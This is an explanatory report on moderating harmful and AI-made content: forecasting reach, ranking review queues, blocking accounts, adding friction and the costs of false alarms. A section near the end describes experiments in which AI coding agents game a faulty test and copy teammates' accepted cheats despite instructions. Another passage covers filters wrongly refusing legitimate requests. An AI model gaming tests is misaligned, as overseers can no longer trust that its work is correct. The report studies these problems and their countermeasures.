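A platform can better forecast a post's reach by waiting, but it can't undo the views the post receives in the meantime. Suppose 10,000 harmful posts arrive together and reviewers have time to remove 500. If left alone, 500 of the posts will each reach 10,000 people, for five million views in all, and the rest will reach hardly anyone. How many views the reviewers prevent depends on how many of the 500 high-reach posts they remove, and on how many people have yet to see those posts when they do.

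The figures below are invented. The improvement in the picks after half an hour loosely follows the Reddit results, and the audience halves after three hours, as engagement with the typical Facebook post did.

| When reviewers choose | Picks that would have spread widely | Audience still to come | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| At upload | 10% | 100% | 500,000 |
| After 30 minutes | 45% | 90% | 2,025,000 |
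| After 3 hours | 60% | 50% | 1,500,000 |
| After 7 hours | 75% | 35% | 1,312,500 |

Waiting half an hour is best here, because by then the picks are more than four times as good and the platform has lost only a tenth of the audience. After that, the audience shrinks faster than the picks improve.

The best time to choose posts is later if people keep responding to the harmful ones for longer, as they do with viral posts on Facebook. If 80% of the views of the widely seen posts were still to come after three hours, choosing then would prevent 2.4 million views. Choosing after half an hour could prevent at most 2.25 million, even if nobody had seen the posts yet. A platform therefore needs to measure how fast each kind of content spreads before it decides how long to watch.

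For some posts, such as fake nudes, the platform shouldn't wait at all for a better forecast of the total audience, because the harm done by the first few views would outweigh the benefit of the forecast.

### How much comes down to luck

A 2006 experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts raised the possibility that nobody can predict popularity well. The same piece of content could become far more popular in one group of people than in a separate group, so even a perfect understanding of the content might not reveal how far it will spread.

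In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman, Watts and colleagues looked for the limit on how accurately retweets can be predicted from information available before a tweet is posted. They took 852 million tweets containing links from February 2015, trained models on the first three weeks and predicted the number of retweets for the last week.

Martin and colleagues measured success with R², the share of the variation in cascade size that a model explains. A model scores 1 if it predicts every size exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average. Models based on content alone scored below 0.05, even when they included how often people had retweeted the same link before. Models based on basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, scored nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets that the user's earlier tweets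 had received raised the score to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete data. A model using only that average did almost as well as one using all the information, which suggests that collecting more data would not have helped much.

One study simulated eight billion cascades on an artificial network of seven million accounts to see how much uncertainty would remain with perfect information. Its predictions used who had started each cascade and exactly how contagious the item was, meaning the average number of further people each sharer would pass it to. When every item was equally contagious, R², the share of variation in cascade size that could be predicted, was about 0.93 at the levels of contagiousness that best matched Twitter. When contagiousness varied by only 15% between items, R² fell to 0.60. The more contagious items produced larger cascades whose sizes varied more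 by chance, and perfect knowledge of the starting conditions could not remove that variation.

The network is much simpler than Twitter, so 0.60 isn't a precise ceiling for real platforms. R² is also a demanding measure, because it depends heavily on the exact sizes of a few enormous cascades, while a review team mainly needs to know which posts to check first.

Cheng and colleagues had already responded to the 2006 experiment by comparing copies of the same photo. They found 983 groups of identical photos uploaded by different users and pages, with 38,073 cascades in total. Typically, one or a few copies in a group got most of the reshares. Given data on the early spread of ten copies from each group, a model identified the one that ended up with the most reshares 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Because the content was the same, the model had to rely on who was sharing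 each copy and how quickly.

Martin and colleagues call this approach "peeking" and say it amounts to predicting that "X will succeed tomorrow because it is successful today." They consider it useful but think it answers a different question, because someone who wants to make a hit film needs to know what will succeed before making it. A moderator can peek because they don't need to know why a fake is spreading. Chance therefore limits a provider's forecast much more than a forecast by a platform that can already see a post spreading quickly.

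### Tests that use information from the future

Forecasts can look better in a study than they would on a live platform. *DeepCas* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2016) introduced a neural network that learns from the structure of a cascade, and researchers have since built increasingly complex models. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2027) argues that the usual way of testing these models is flawed.

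Researchers usually split cascades at random into training and test sets, so a model may be trained on a cascade from Friday and tested on one from the Wednesday before. The Friday cascade can reveal which users were about to become active, or that a burst of activity was coming across the whole platform. A moderator working on Wednesday would not have that information.

Peng and colleagues retested seven models by training them on earlier data and having them predict later data, instead of dividing the data at random. For citations of physics papers, which spread from paper to paper somewhat as posts spread between users, every model's error rose by 38% to 151%. The model that had ranked first under random division no longer did.

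The results for social media were mixed. On Twitter data, the error fell for six of the seven models. On data from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, it fell for four and rose for three, in one case by 55%. Some of the change in error may come from a change in the task rather than from removing leaked information. With random division, the models receive data from a fixed period after the start of each cascade, whereas the time-ordered test uses calendar periods and includes cascades already under way.

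Cheng et al. split their photos at random into training and test sets, so their 79.5% may be somewhat too high. Martin et al. and Dogan et al. trained on earlier posts and tested on later ones. All three teams found that content predicted little, so leakage between training and test data is unlikely to explain that result.

A forecasting model is also likely to go out of date. In the Weibo data, only about 10% of the users active in either of two neighbouring hours were active in both. If a model has mainly learned which users spread content, its predictions would soon depend on users who have stopped posting.

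### How far AI-made posts travel

None of these forecasting studies reports separate results for AI-made posts. The best evidence on their reach comes from retrospective studies, such as Drolsbach and colleagues' analysis of misleading posts on X. Before any adjustment, the AI-made posts had 40% more views on average than the others. Adjusting for differences in accounts, topics, format and similar factors reduced that gap to the 12% mentioned earlier.

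The accounts behind the AI-made posts had about a third fewer followers on average, roughly 596,000 against 882,000. A forecast based mainly on follower counts would therefore tend to underestimate how far AI fakes spread.

Even so, knowing that AI made a post adds only a little to a forecast. AI-made posts had a 16% advantage in reposts, whereas posts with images received 30% more reposts than posts without pictures or video, and posts with videos received 46% more. A platform that wants to find posts likely to spread would learn more from their format than from an AI detector, and far more from the first half-hour of engagement.

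These averages describe posts that had already reached an audience. The posts in the study had more than 168 billion views in total, or about two million each, so the study can't show whether a new AI fake is more likely to spread than a new post of another kind. Researchers would need to follow AI-made posts from upload, including those that nobody shares, to find that out.

### Which post to review first

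Platforms already use estimates of harm and reach to decide which posts their reviewers see next, as Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*. Software removes posts that clearly break the rules and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers, who can't check them all. The aim is to review posts in the order that minimises views of rule-breaking ones.

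LinkedIn has ranked posts by the probability that they break a rule. Meta has multiplied that probability by the post's views in the most recent period. Another method, which researchers considered in a simulator of Meta's review system, multiplies the probability by the number of views still to come. An invented example shows how much the choice matters:

| Post | Chance of breaking a rule | Views in the last hour | Predicted future views | Chance × last hour's views | Chance × future views |
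|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an obvious fake with a small audience | 90% | 100 | 1,000 | 90 | 900 |
| B, a doubtful post that is fading | 30% | 2,000 | 500 | 600 | 150 |
| C, a doubtful post that is about to take off | 20% | 50 | 20,000 | 10 | 4,000 |

Ranking by probability alone puts A first, ranking by recent views puts B first, and ranking by predicted future views puts C first. C is the right choice if the forecast is correct, but its score depends on the forecast more than the other two scores do.

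Posts join the queue at different ages, so the platform needs a forecast that works at any point in a post's life. Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues (2020) present such a method in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* and name detecting harmful viral content as one use. The method combines fixed facts about the post and its author with the growth in views so far. The researchers tested it on hundreds of thousands of items from public Facebook pages.

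Gocmen and colleagues point out that ranking posts by recent or future views ignores the chance to learn more by waiting. In their example, a reviewer can check one post per period, and each period brings one text post and one video, which are equally likely to break the rules. The text post gets two views per period for five periods. The video gets three views in its first period and then, with equal probability, either zero or six views in each of the next four.

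The new video has more views now than the text post (three versus two) and a higher expected total (15 versus ten), so both methods always send the reviewer to the video. The reviewer never checks a text post, which adds ten views per period.

Suppose the reviewer leaves each new video alone for one period. The video gets three views in that time, but the reviewer learns whether it is spreading. If it is, the reviewer removes it at the start of the next period. If not, the reviewer checks the new text post instead. Half the text posts then get a review, so the average is three views for the video plus five for the unreviewed text posts, or eight per period.

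A simpler rule proposed for real queues adds the views from the last period to a capped prediction of future views, then multiplies the total by the probability of a violation. The cap prevents a post with a small chance of breaking the rules from moving ahead in the queue only because it might spread very widely.

In a simulation using the daily view counts of 14,041 real YouTube videos and invented probabilities of a violation, violating videos received at least 3.6% fewer views under this rule than under the two existing methods that use view counts. The rule could also match those methods with 11–20% fewer reviews. A version given the videos' actual future views did much better, so forecasting errors still substantially reduced the rule's effectiveness.

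Daily counts are too coarse to test how well the rule would work on a post that gets half its engagement in three hours. The simulation also assumed that rule-breaking videos spread like other videos, which may be slightly wrong for AI fakes if they spread further.

None of these ranking methods accounts for how serious a violation is. Suppose a fake nude has a 90% chance of breaking the rules and 200 expected views, and a spam post has a 60% chance and 50,000 expected views. Multiplying these gives scores of 180 and 30,000, so the spam is reviewed first. A platform could also multiply each score by a weight for severity, but to reverse the order it would have to treat one view of the nude as at least 167 times as harmful as one view of the spam. It may be simpler to send suspected intimate images to a separate queue, where expected views don't affect how soon someone looks at them.

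## Slowing spread by acting on accounts, links and sharing

A review queue handles posts one at a time. A platform can also suspend accounts that often pass on harmful content, change whose posts people see, or make sharing harder for everyone. These measures can slow the spread of a fake before anyone has recognised it, but they also affect harmless posts.

Researchers have tested measures that act on accounts, links and sharing mostly on misinformation shared by people and simple bots, so the results apply to AI fakes only if users respond to them in much the same way as they do to that misinformation. Recent experiments with AI agents are an exception, because the models in those experiments both produced the bad output and copied it from each other.

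### Choosing which accounts to act on

*Limiting the Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Budak, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2011) considers how to fight a false claim with a campaign of corrections. The campaign can start from only a few accounts, so the platform has to choose the ones that will leave the fewest people believing the claim. Researchers now call this problem influence blocking.

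A common model of the spread works in steps:

1. At first, only the original poster has the claim.
2. Each account that believes the claim gets one chance to pass it to each of its followers. Every link has its own probability of success.
3. The new believers then try to convince their own followers, and so on until a step adds nobody.
4. Corrections spread by the same rules. An account keeps whichever message arrives first, or the correction if both arrive in the same step.

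If each link has a 10% chance of passing on the claim, someone who follows two believers has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of believing it, compared with 10% for someone who follows one.

A platform can't try every set of accounts, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 out of 1,000. The greedy method simulates the effect of choosing each account on its own and keeps the best one. It then adds the account that most improves the result, and repeats this step until the budget is used up.

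The greedy method is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result, apart from errors in the simulations, if two conditions hold. First, adding an account never makes the result worse. Second, an account never adds more to a larger selection than to a smaller one inside it, which is a form of diminishing returns called submodularity.

Suppose the account that posts the mayor's picture has three followers, Anna, Ben and Carla. Anna has four followers, while Ben and Carla have the same 20 followers. Everyone who sees the picture believes and reshares it, so without any intervention it fools 27 people. The platform can act on two accounts.

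| Action | Accounts chosen | People spared, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Block two accounts, using the greedy method | Anna, then Ben | 6 |
| Block the best two accounts | Ben and Carla | 22 |
| Start corrections immediately | Ben, then Anna | 26 |
| Start corrections one step late | Any two of the 24 people further out | 2 |
| Warn two people in advance, with each warning working half the time | Ben, then Carla | 16 on average |

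Blocking Anna spares her and her four followers. Blocking Ben spares only Ben, because Carla still passes the picture to the 20 followers they share. The greedy method therefore starts with Anna and ends up sparing six people, 27% of the 22 it could have spared by blocking Ben and Carla. The guarantee doesn't apply because the second condition fails: blocking Carla spares one person if Ben is still active but 21 if the platform has already blocked him.

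A correction from Ben helps much more than blocking him. It reaches the 20 shared followers one step before Carla can pass them the picture, so they keep believing the correction. If the correction starts one step late, Anna, Ben and Carla already believe the picture, and the platform can protect only the two people it contacts directly.

The warnings have diminishing returns. If a warning works, the person recognises the fake and posts a correction. Warning Carla alone would spare 10.5 people on average, but warning her after Ben adds only 5.5, because half the time Ben has already protected the followers they share. *Network Prebunking Problem* (Furutani, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025) proves that the greedy guarantee always holds for warnings in this kind of model if a claim and its correction are equally likely to cross any given link.

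### Blocking, correcting and warning compared

Furutani and colleagues also compared the three approaches on two networks of Twitter users who had shared true and false news stories, one with 30,813 accounts and the other with 75,915. They estimated each user's gullibility from the proportion of the user's shared stories that were false, then simulated the spread of a false story 1,000 times for each choice of up to 200 accounts.

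In the simulations, blocking accounts reduced the spread most. Corrections that started immediately did about as well, because an account that spreads the correction also stops passing on the false story. Corrections that started one step late were much less effective. Even the strongest warnings tested did worse than blocking or immediate corrections, because a person who has been warned may still share the story.

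Each approach used its own model of spread, so the comparison shows only how much each reduced spread compared with doing nothing in that model. The models also assume that anyone who gets the correction first believes it. Furutani and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject a correction that conflicts with their politics, and they cite earlier research in which corrections mainly reached people who already doubted the false claim.

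Warnings still have an advantage because a platform can give them before it knows what the next fake will be. They usually teach people to recognise common tricks, such as impersonation and emotional manipulation, through a short video or a game. But the effect can fade, and it depends on who is warned. In the simulations, warning random users achieved almost nothing. The best method warned people who were likely both to receive the false story and to believe it.

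Finding those people can take a lot of computing. On networks of only 500 accounts, the ordinary greedy method took 1 to 17 hours, depending on how many simulations it ran for each choice. Furutani and colleagues' method follows only the most probable route between two accounts and ignores very unlikely routes. It took about 20 seconds and did nearly as well.

Community Notes on X are often slow enough to make corrections weak in these models. In Chrysidis and colleagues' data, it typically took almost 12 hours for someone to propose a note on an AI image. If posts on X get most of their views as quickly as posts on Facebook do, most notes on AI images arrive after most of the audience has seen the post.

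This delay may do less harm in practice than in the model, because a note stays attached to the post, where later viewers can read it. In the model, a correction has to spread from account to account by itself. Late notes should therefore be most useful on posts that keep attracting viewers for days.

### Removing accounts and communities

After Facebook acted against anti-vaccine content, people rebuilt the network, whereas influence-blocking models assume that it stays the same. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022) studied about a million posts from 488 public pages and groups that discussed vaccines, from November 2019 to February 2022. Facebook began removing more anti-vaccine content in late 2020, and the study used earlier trends to predict what would have happened without the new policy.

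Anti-vaccine pages had 51% fewer posts than predicted, and anti-vaccine groups had 63% fewer. Engagement on the pages averaged 37% below the prediction but repeatedly returned to the predicted range, while engagement in the groups averaged 52% above the prediction. Posts on pro-vaccine pages also fell by 26%, so the policy seems to have affected pro-vaccine content too.

The anti-vaccine pages regularly linked to each other, so followers who lost one page could find another. The proportion of these links fell by an average of 54% after the policy began but was back at the predicted level by June 2021. The share of links to less moderated platforms, especially the video site Bitchute, rose tenfold.

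Timing probably explains some of the recovery. COVID-19 vaccines became widely available in 2021, and engagement in pro-vaccine groups was also 52% above the prediction on average, which suggests people were talking about vaccines more. Broniatowski and colleagues found that their simulation matched the data best if removals increased demand for anti-vaccine content in the remaining pages and groups. That fits Simon, Altay and Mercier's view that committed readers seek out false stories, though a simulation can't prove it.

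Reddit's June 2020 ban of about 2,000 communities for hateful or abusive content had a clearer but modest effect. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (*Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, 2025) followed 16,828 regular users of 15 popular banned communities. To separate the effect of the ban from general trends on Reddit, they compared changes in these users' behaviour with changes among regular users of three large communities that stayed open.

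After the ban, 15.6% of the affected users stopped commenting on the rest of Reddit, compared with 1.8% of the comparison group. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, according to software that scored their comments. But 5% of users became over 70% more toxic. Cima and colleagues found that this group didn't generally become more active or attract more engagement, so its effect on other users was probably limited. They couldn't follow people who moved to other sites, but they cite earlier research in which users who moved after such bans became much less active, though some became more extreme.

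Bans may work better against automated accounts than against people. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, collected 268,280 U.S. tweets from 2011 to 2021 about 81 false claims on cancer. They used a classifier to find tweets that supported the claims, then Botometer to estimate which accounts were bots. They looked for lasting changes after Twitter introduced removals in February 2017, reduced visibility in June 2018, and labels and other information in September 2020.

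The estimated number of bots spreading these claims fell by 84% after removals began, 87% after Twitter started reducing visibility and 72% after it introduced labels. Posts by bots fell by 98% after removals began and 86% after Twitter started reducing visibility, but did not change significantly after it introduced labels. None of the measures significantly changed the number of people spreading the claims or how often they posted.

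The result for people is weaker than it sounds because its margin of error includes both a halving and an almost sixfold rise in the number of people spreading the claims. A third of the accounts had no bot score, often because Twitter had already suspended them or their owners had deleted them, so the bot estimates leave out many of the accounts that removals hit most directly. The study also ends before language models made it easy to run automated accounts that write like people, and such accounts may be harder to identify.

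Other research suggests that removals can affect people too. Karami and colleagues list nine earlier tests of removal, and six found a significant effect. Only one looked specifically at human users. That study, by McCabe and colleagues in 2024, examined Twitter's removals after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and found a significant reduction. Removing an account can reduce misinformation even if it deters nobody else, because the account can no longer post or reshare.

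### Slowing down everyone's sharing

A platform that doesn't know which accounts to remove can make sharing slightly harder for everyone, which researchers call adding friction. WhatsApp, for example, stops users from forwarding a message to more than five contacts at once.

In *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023) simulated a network in which users either create posts or reshare what they see, usually whatever is most engaging. They added friction by blocking some reshares at random. This reduced the number of posts but didn't improve their average quality, because it stopped good and bad posts equally.

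The researchers then let users learn from the interruption, as they might from a short quiz about the platform's rules. Users who had learned chose posts by quality the next time they shared. Blocking one reshare in ten raised average quality by more than a third if everyone learned, and by less if only half did. Blocking more reshares brought no further gain, because it also stopped users from sharing the better posts they now chose. It is not known how well real users would learn, and Jahn and colleagues proposed a field experiment to find out.

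Friction would help with the mayor's picture even if nobody learned anything, because fewer people would see it. But it would also reduce the number of people who saw an accurate news report about her.

A more selective limit holds back a post once its engagement reaches a set threshold, until a person has reviewed it. This doesn't require predicting which posts will go viral, since it acts on engagement each post has already received. A low threshold stops a harmful post while its audience is still small, but it also sends reviewers many more harmless posts.

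Changing the feed also affects how content spreads, because users can share only what they see. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model determines which posts each user sees, and the other determines whether the user retweets them. The researchers could change either part and compare the simulated outcomes.

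One study simulated warnings about manipulation techniques and prompts that remind people to think about accuracy, using effects measured in earlier experiments. Both acted only on content from untrustworthy sources. The warnings cut retweets of that content by an average of 1.6 per user per month, and the prompts by 0.3. Neither changed how far the audiences of different politicians and outlets were separated into groups.

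Showing posts in chronological order instead of by recommendation cut retweets by about as much as the warnings, 1.5 per user, but it affected trustworthy and untrustworthy sources alike. It also brought the separate audiences closer together in every simulation when all users received it. Pisani and colleagues conclude that changing what people see does more for the structure of a debate than changing how they respond. For stopping harmful posts, though, their results slightly favour warnings, because these reduced retweets of the sources the platform was worried about. They assumed that a warning's effect lasts a full month, which may be too generous.

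Platforms can combine several measures. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) adapted a model of infectious disease to the spread of false stories on Twitter during the 2020 US election. In simulations, removals, reduced visibility and prompts to users each had little effect alone, but combining them could substantially reduce misinformation.

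The earlier example of the mayor's picture shows how several weak measures can add up. Each group of viewers there brings in a new group 80% as large, and 5,000 people see the picture in total. A measure that cuts resharing by 10% lowers the 80% to 72% and the total to about 3,570. Three such measures, each cutting the remaining reshares by 10%, lower the total to about 2,400.

Real measures may overlap, for instance if the same people respond to warnings and read labels. Pisani and colleagues point out that Bak-Coleman and colleagues modelled total engagement, without a network of accounts or a recommendation system. The model's results therefore support combining measures, but a platform can't use them to choose which accounts or links to act on, or to predict whether users would get around the measures as they did on Facebook.

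### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

AI agents that work in teams can pass on bad behaviour without a social media platform. They often read each other's code, notes and messages, so one agent's output becomes part of another's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how far cheating spreads this way.

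The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified and not to cheat. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

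For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent worked on the same problem for five rounds and could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later.

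Smaller experiments give stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating, because they changed only what an agent could see. When the shared record contained one teammate's accepted cheat, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when it contained none. Other models responded differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for all Claude models, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

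Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer checked each submission and approved one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them how to pass the faulty test.

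Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially early. After another agent warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. Repeating a warning also helped. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after a second. In the networks of 256 agents, warnings held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

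Acting early helped in Vaid's experiment, as it does with corrections on social media, but for a different reason. A late correction on social media misses people who have already seen the claim. The agents in Vaid's experiment received the warning, but most followed the system's earlier approval instead. A system that accepts work only after hidden tests, as Vaid recommends, would avoid giving that early approval.

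Cheating is the only way to pass the faulty test, which also gives agents a motive that someone who shares a false news story may lack. Even seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. Correcting the test would remove that motive, whereas Facebook can't so easily remove people's interest in anti-vaccine stories. Telling agents that the test was faulty was a poor substitute for correcting it, since this reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna.

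The company running a team of agents has much more control than a social media platform. It can decide which agents read each other's work, delete a bad example from every record, or replace an agent with a fresh copy, without restricting anyone's speech. Fresh copies seem to reduce cheating. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

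Identical copies of an agent have the same weaknesses, so a cheat that works on one is likely to work on many others. People in a social network vary more in what they believe and share.

Influence blocking should in principle be easier among agents, because the company knows every link and can cut any of them. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when neighbours mostly shared the same neighbours. The experiment was too small to establish that difference, so it only hints at which links matter. Vaid also did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop other agents from copying it.

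## What false alarms cost at each stage

Friction on sharing slows accurate news along with fakes, and an input filter blocks questions that the model would have answered safely. Every monitor raises some false alarms. The total harm they do depends on how many there are for each harmful item caught, and on how each one affects the person involved.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1 chatbot exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones. Out of a billion exchanges, it would block 95,000 of the 100,000 harmful ones and about 500,000 harmless ones. Only about 16% of the blocked exchanges would be harmful, because harmless exchanges are so much more common.

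The general formula is

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, s is the share of harmful items that the monitor catches, and f is its false-positive rate. When b is tiny, f matters much more than s. Catching every harmful exchange would raise precision only from 16% to 17%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 28%.

The table below applies the formula to a million items at two stages, using illustrative figures. The 0.05% and 0.38% come from the refusal rates of Anthropic's newer and older weapons filters, and the other inputs are invented.

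| What the monitor examines | Harmful items per million | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every exchange | 100 | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Every exchange | 100 | 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 2.4% |
| Reported posts | 50,000 | 0.38% | 47,500 | 3,610 | 93% |
| Reported posts | 50,000 | 10% | 47,500 | 95,000 | 33% |

Users don't report most harmless posts, so a complaints team sees a higher share of harmful ones, which alone could raise the same filter's precision from 2.4% to 93%. But reported posts are usually harder to judge than average ones, since people also report tasteless jokes and angry political arguments. If this raised the filter's false-positive rate to 10%, two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Checking only fast-spreading posts probably raises the share of harmful posts less, because harmless posts, such as clips of football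 goals, also spread fast, but each correct flag prevents more views.

Comments on real platforms suggest how much the base rate can change. *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), from The Future of Free Speech, tracked about 1.28 million comments on 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Legal experts assessed comments that disappeared within two weeks. Truong and colleagues estimated from these results that 0.9% of all comments on the French YouTube channels were illegal, compared with 12.5% of those that disappeared. On the German Facebook pages, the shares were 0.002% and 0.3%. The calculation assumes that no illegal comment stayed up, so it probably exaggerates the difference.

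### From a refused answer to a police report

Many false positives at generation do the user little harm. A novelist whose chatbot refuses to describe a poisoning can rephrase the request and may have an answer within a minute. The harm is greater for a carer who asks how much of a medicine is dangerous, or for a security analyst who urgently needs to know what a piece of attack code does, and some of these people will give up without an answer.

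When a filter wrongly blocks a request at generation, hardly anyone but the user notices. The provider knows that its filter blocked something but often can't tell whether the request was legitimate, and no audience knows that an answer is missing. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the policies of 14 text and image generators, collected in late 2024. Only five clearly explained how to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions rather than blocked prompts or outputs. Only three tools had policies that discussed feedback from users who thought a block was mistaken. The image generator DreamStudio told users who were unhappy with a blurred image to try a different prompt.

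Gao and colleagues also studied Reddit discussions of six of these tools. According to a University of Chicago summary of the study, filters blocked some fiction writers' historical and fantasy scenes for violence, and identical requests sometimes got different results. One user was "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and had stopped using the tool. People with a complaint are more likely to post, so the discussions can't show how common such blocks are.

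Wrongly deleting a post harms its audience as well as its author, and followers may notice that it has gone. The author also has more ways to object. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a specific reason for each moderation action (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, *The DSA Transparency Database*, 2025). The author can then complain to the platform and take the case to an independent dispute body or a court. But one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, took 65 days on average to reach a decision (*Transparency Report*, 2026), which is too late for a post about the following week's election.

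A banned user can lose contacts, years of posts and sometimes an income. Bans are also harder to contest. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts, but by the end of March 2026 platforms had supplied the content it needed for a decision in fewer than 150 of those cases. It overturned about a third of those bans. When a platform supplies nothing, the centre may make a default decision in the user's favour, but platforms don't have to carry out its decisions.

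AI providers ban accounts too. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) records 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals, so about 4% of appeals succeeded. The campaign site No AI Lockout cites Anthropic figures for the second half of 2025 that put the success rate at about 3%. These low rates could mean that Anthropic makes few mistakes or that its reviewers seldom change their minds. The question matters more now because bans have increased. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months.

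The most damaging false positive is probably a mistaken report of child sexual abuse. Companies send these reports to NCMEC, which passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 2.6 million for the last quarter of 2025. If 1% of OpenAI's reports were wrong, the company would have made almost 1,300 mistakes in six months. A parent who uploaded a photograph of a child's rash might learn of the report only when a police officer called. Restoring the parent's account would not end the investigation, and Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about this kind of material.

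### How often platforms get it wrong

In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it was removing millions of items a day, so the estimate implies hundreds of thousands of mistakes daily.

Meta now measures its precision by re-examining samples of the content it has acted on (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram (Meta, *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). By the middle of 2026, it was about 91% and 92% (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). The reviewers apply Meta's own rules, so a removal counts as correct even if the rule is too broad. Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1%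 of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Because the total is huge, even a small share can mean many wrongful removals. For example, 0.1% of 100 billion items is 100 million.

Some of the improvement comes from removing less. In 2025, Meta began relying more on user reports for less serious violations, instead of searching for them itself. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives Meta's estimate that mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, but violent content and harassment rose after the changes. Social Media Today points out that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes, and that Meta's proactive action on bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%.

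Appeals provide another measure. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed during the Digital Services Act's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculates a rate of 39% for the second half of 2025, based on 45.3 million complaints. TikTok reversed 46% of its decisions and YouTube less than 10%. The total also covers shopping sites, some of which reversed more than 90%. All these figures come from the platforms themselves.

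A reversal rate of 39% can overstate the share of removals that were mistaken, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 90 of them were harmless, which is close to Meta's reported error rate. If 30% of the wronged users appeal and 5% of the others do, the platform receives about 73 appeals. Of these, 27 (37%) come from wronged users, while the other 63 wronged users don't appeal. A high reversal rate is therefore compatible with a precision above 90%.

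Very few users go on to take a dispute to an independent body. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision, but default decisions probably inflate that figure. At Appeals Centre Europe, 72% of decisions were defaults. When the centre could examine the content, it overturned 52% of removals.

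Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee a remedy either. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures from User Rights, the dispute body where Eder and Russo work. TikTok's final handling of the content matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's did in about 13%.

In the study of vanished comments, experts checked whether deleted comments were legal. Between 87.5% and 99.7% were, depending on the country and platform. On average, more than 56% were general expressions of opinion, with no attack or hate speech. The Future of Free Speech concludes that removing too much legal content may be a bigger problem than leaving illegal content up.

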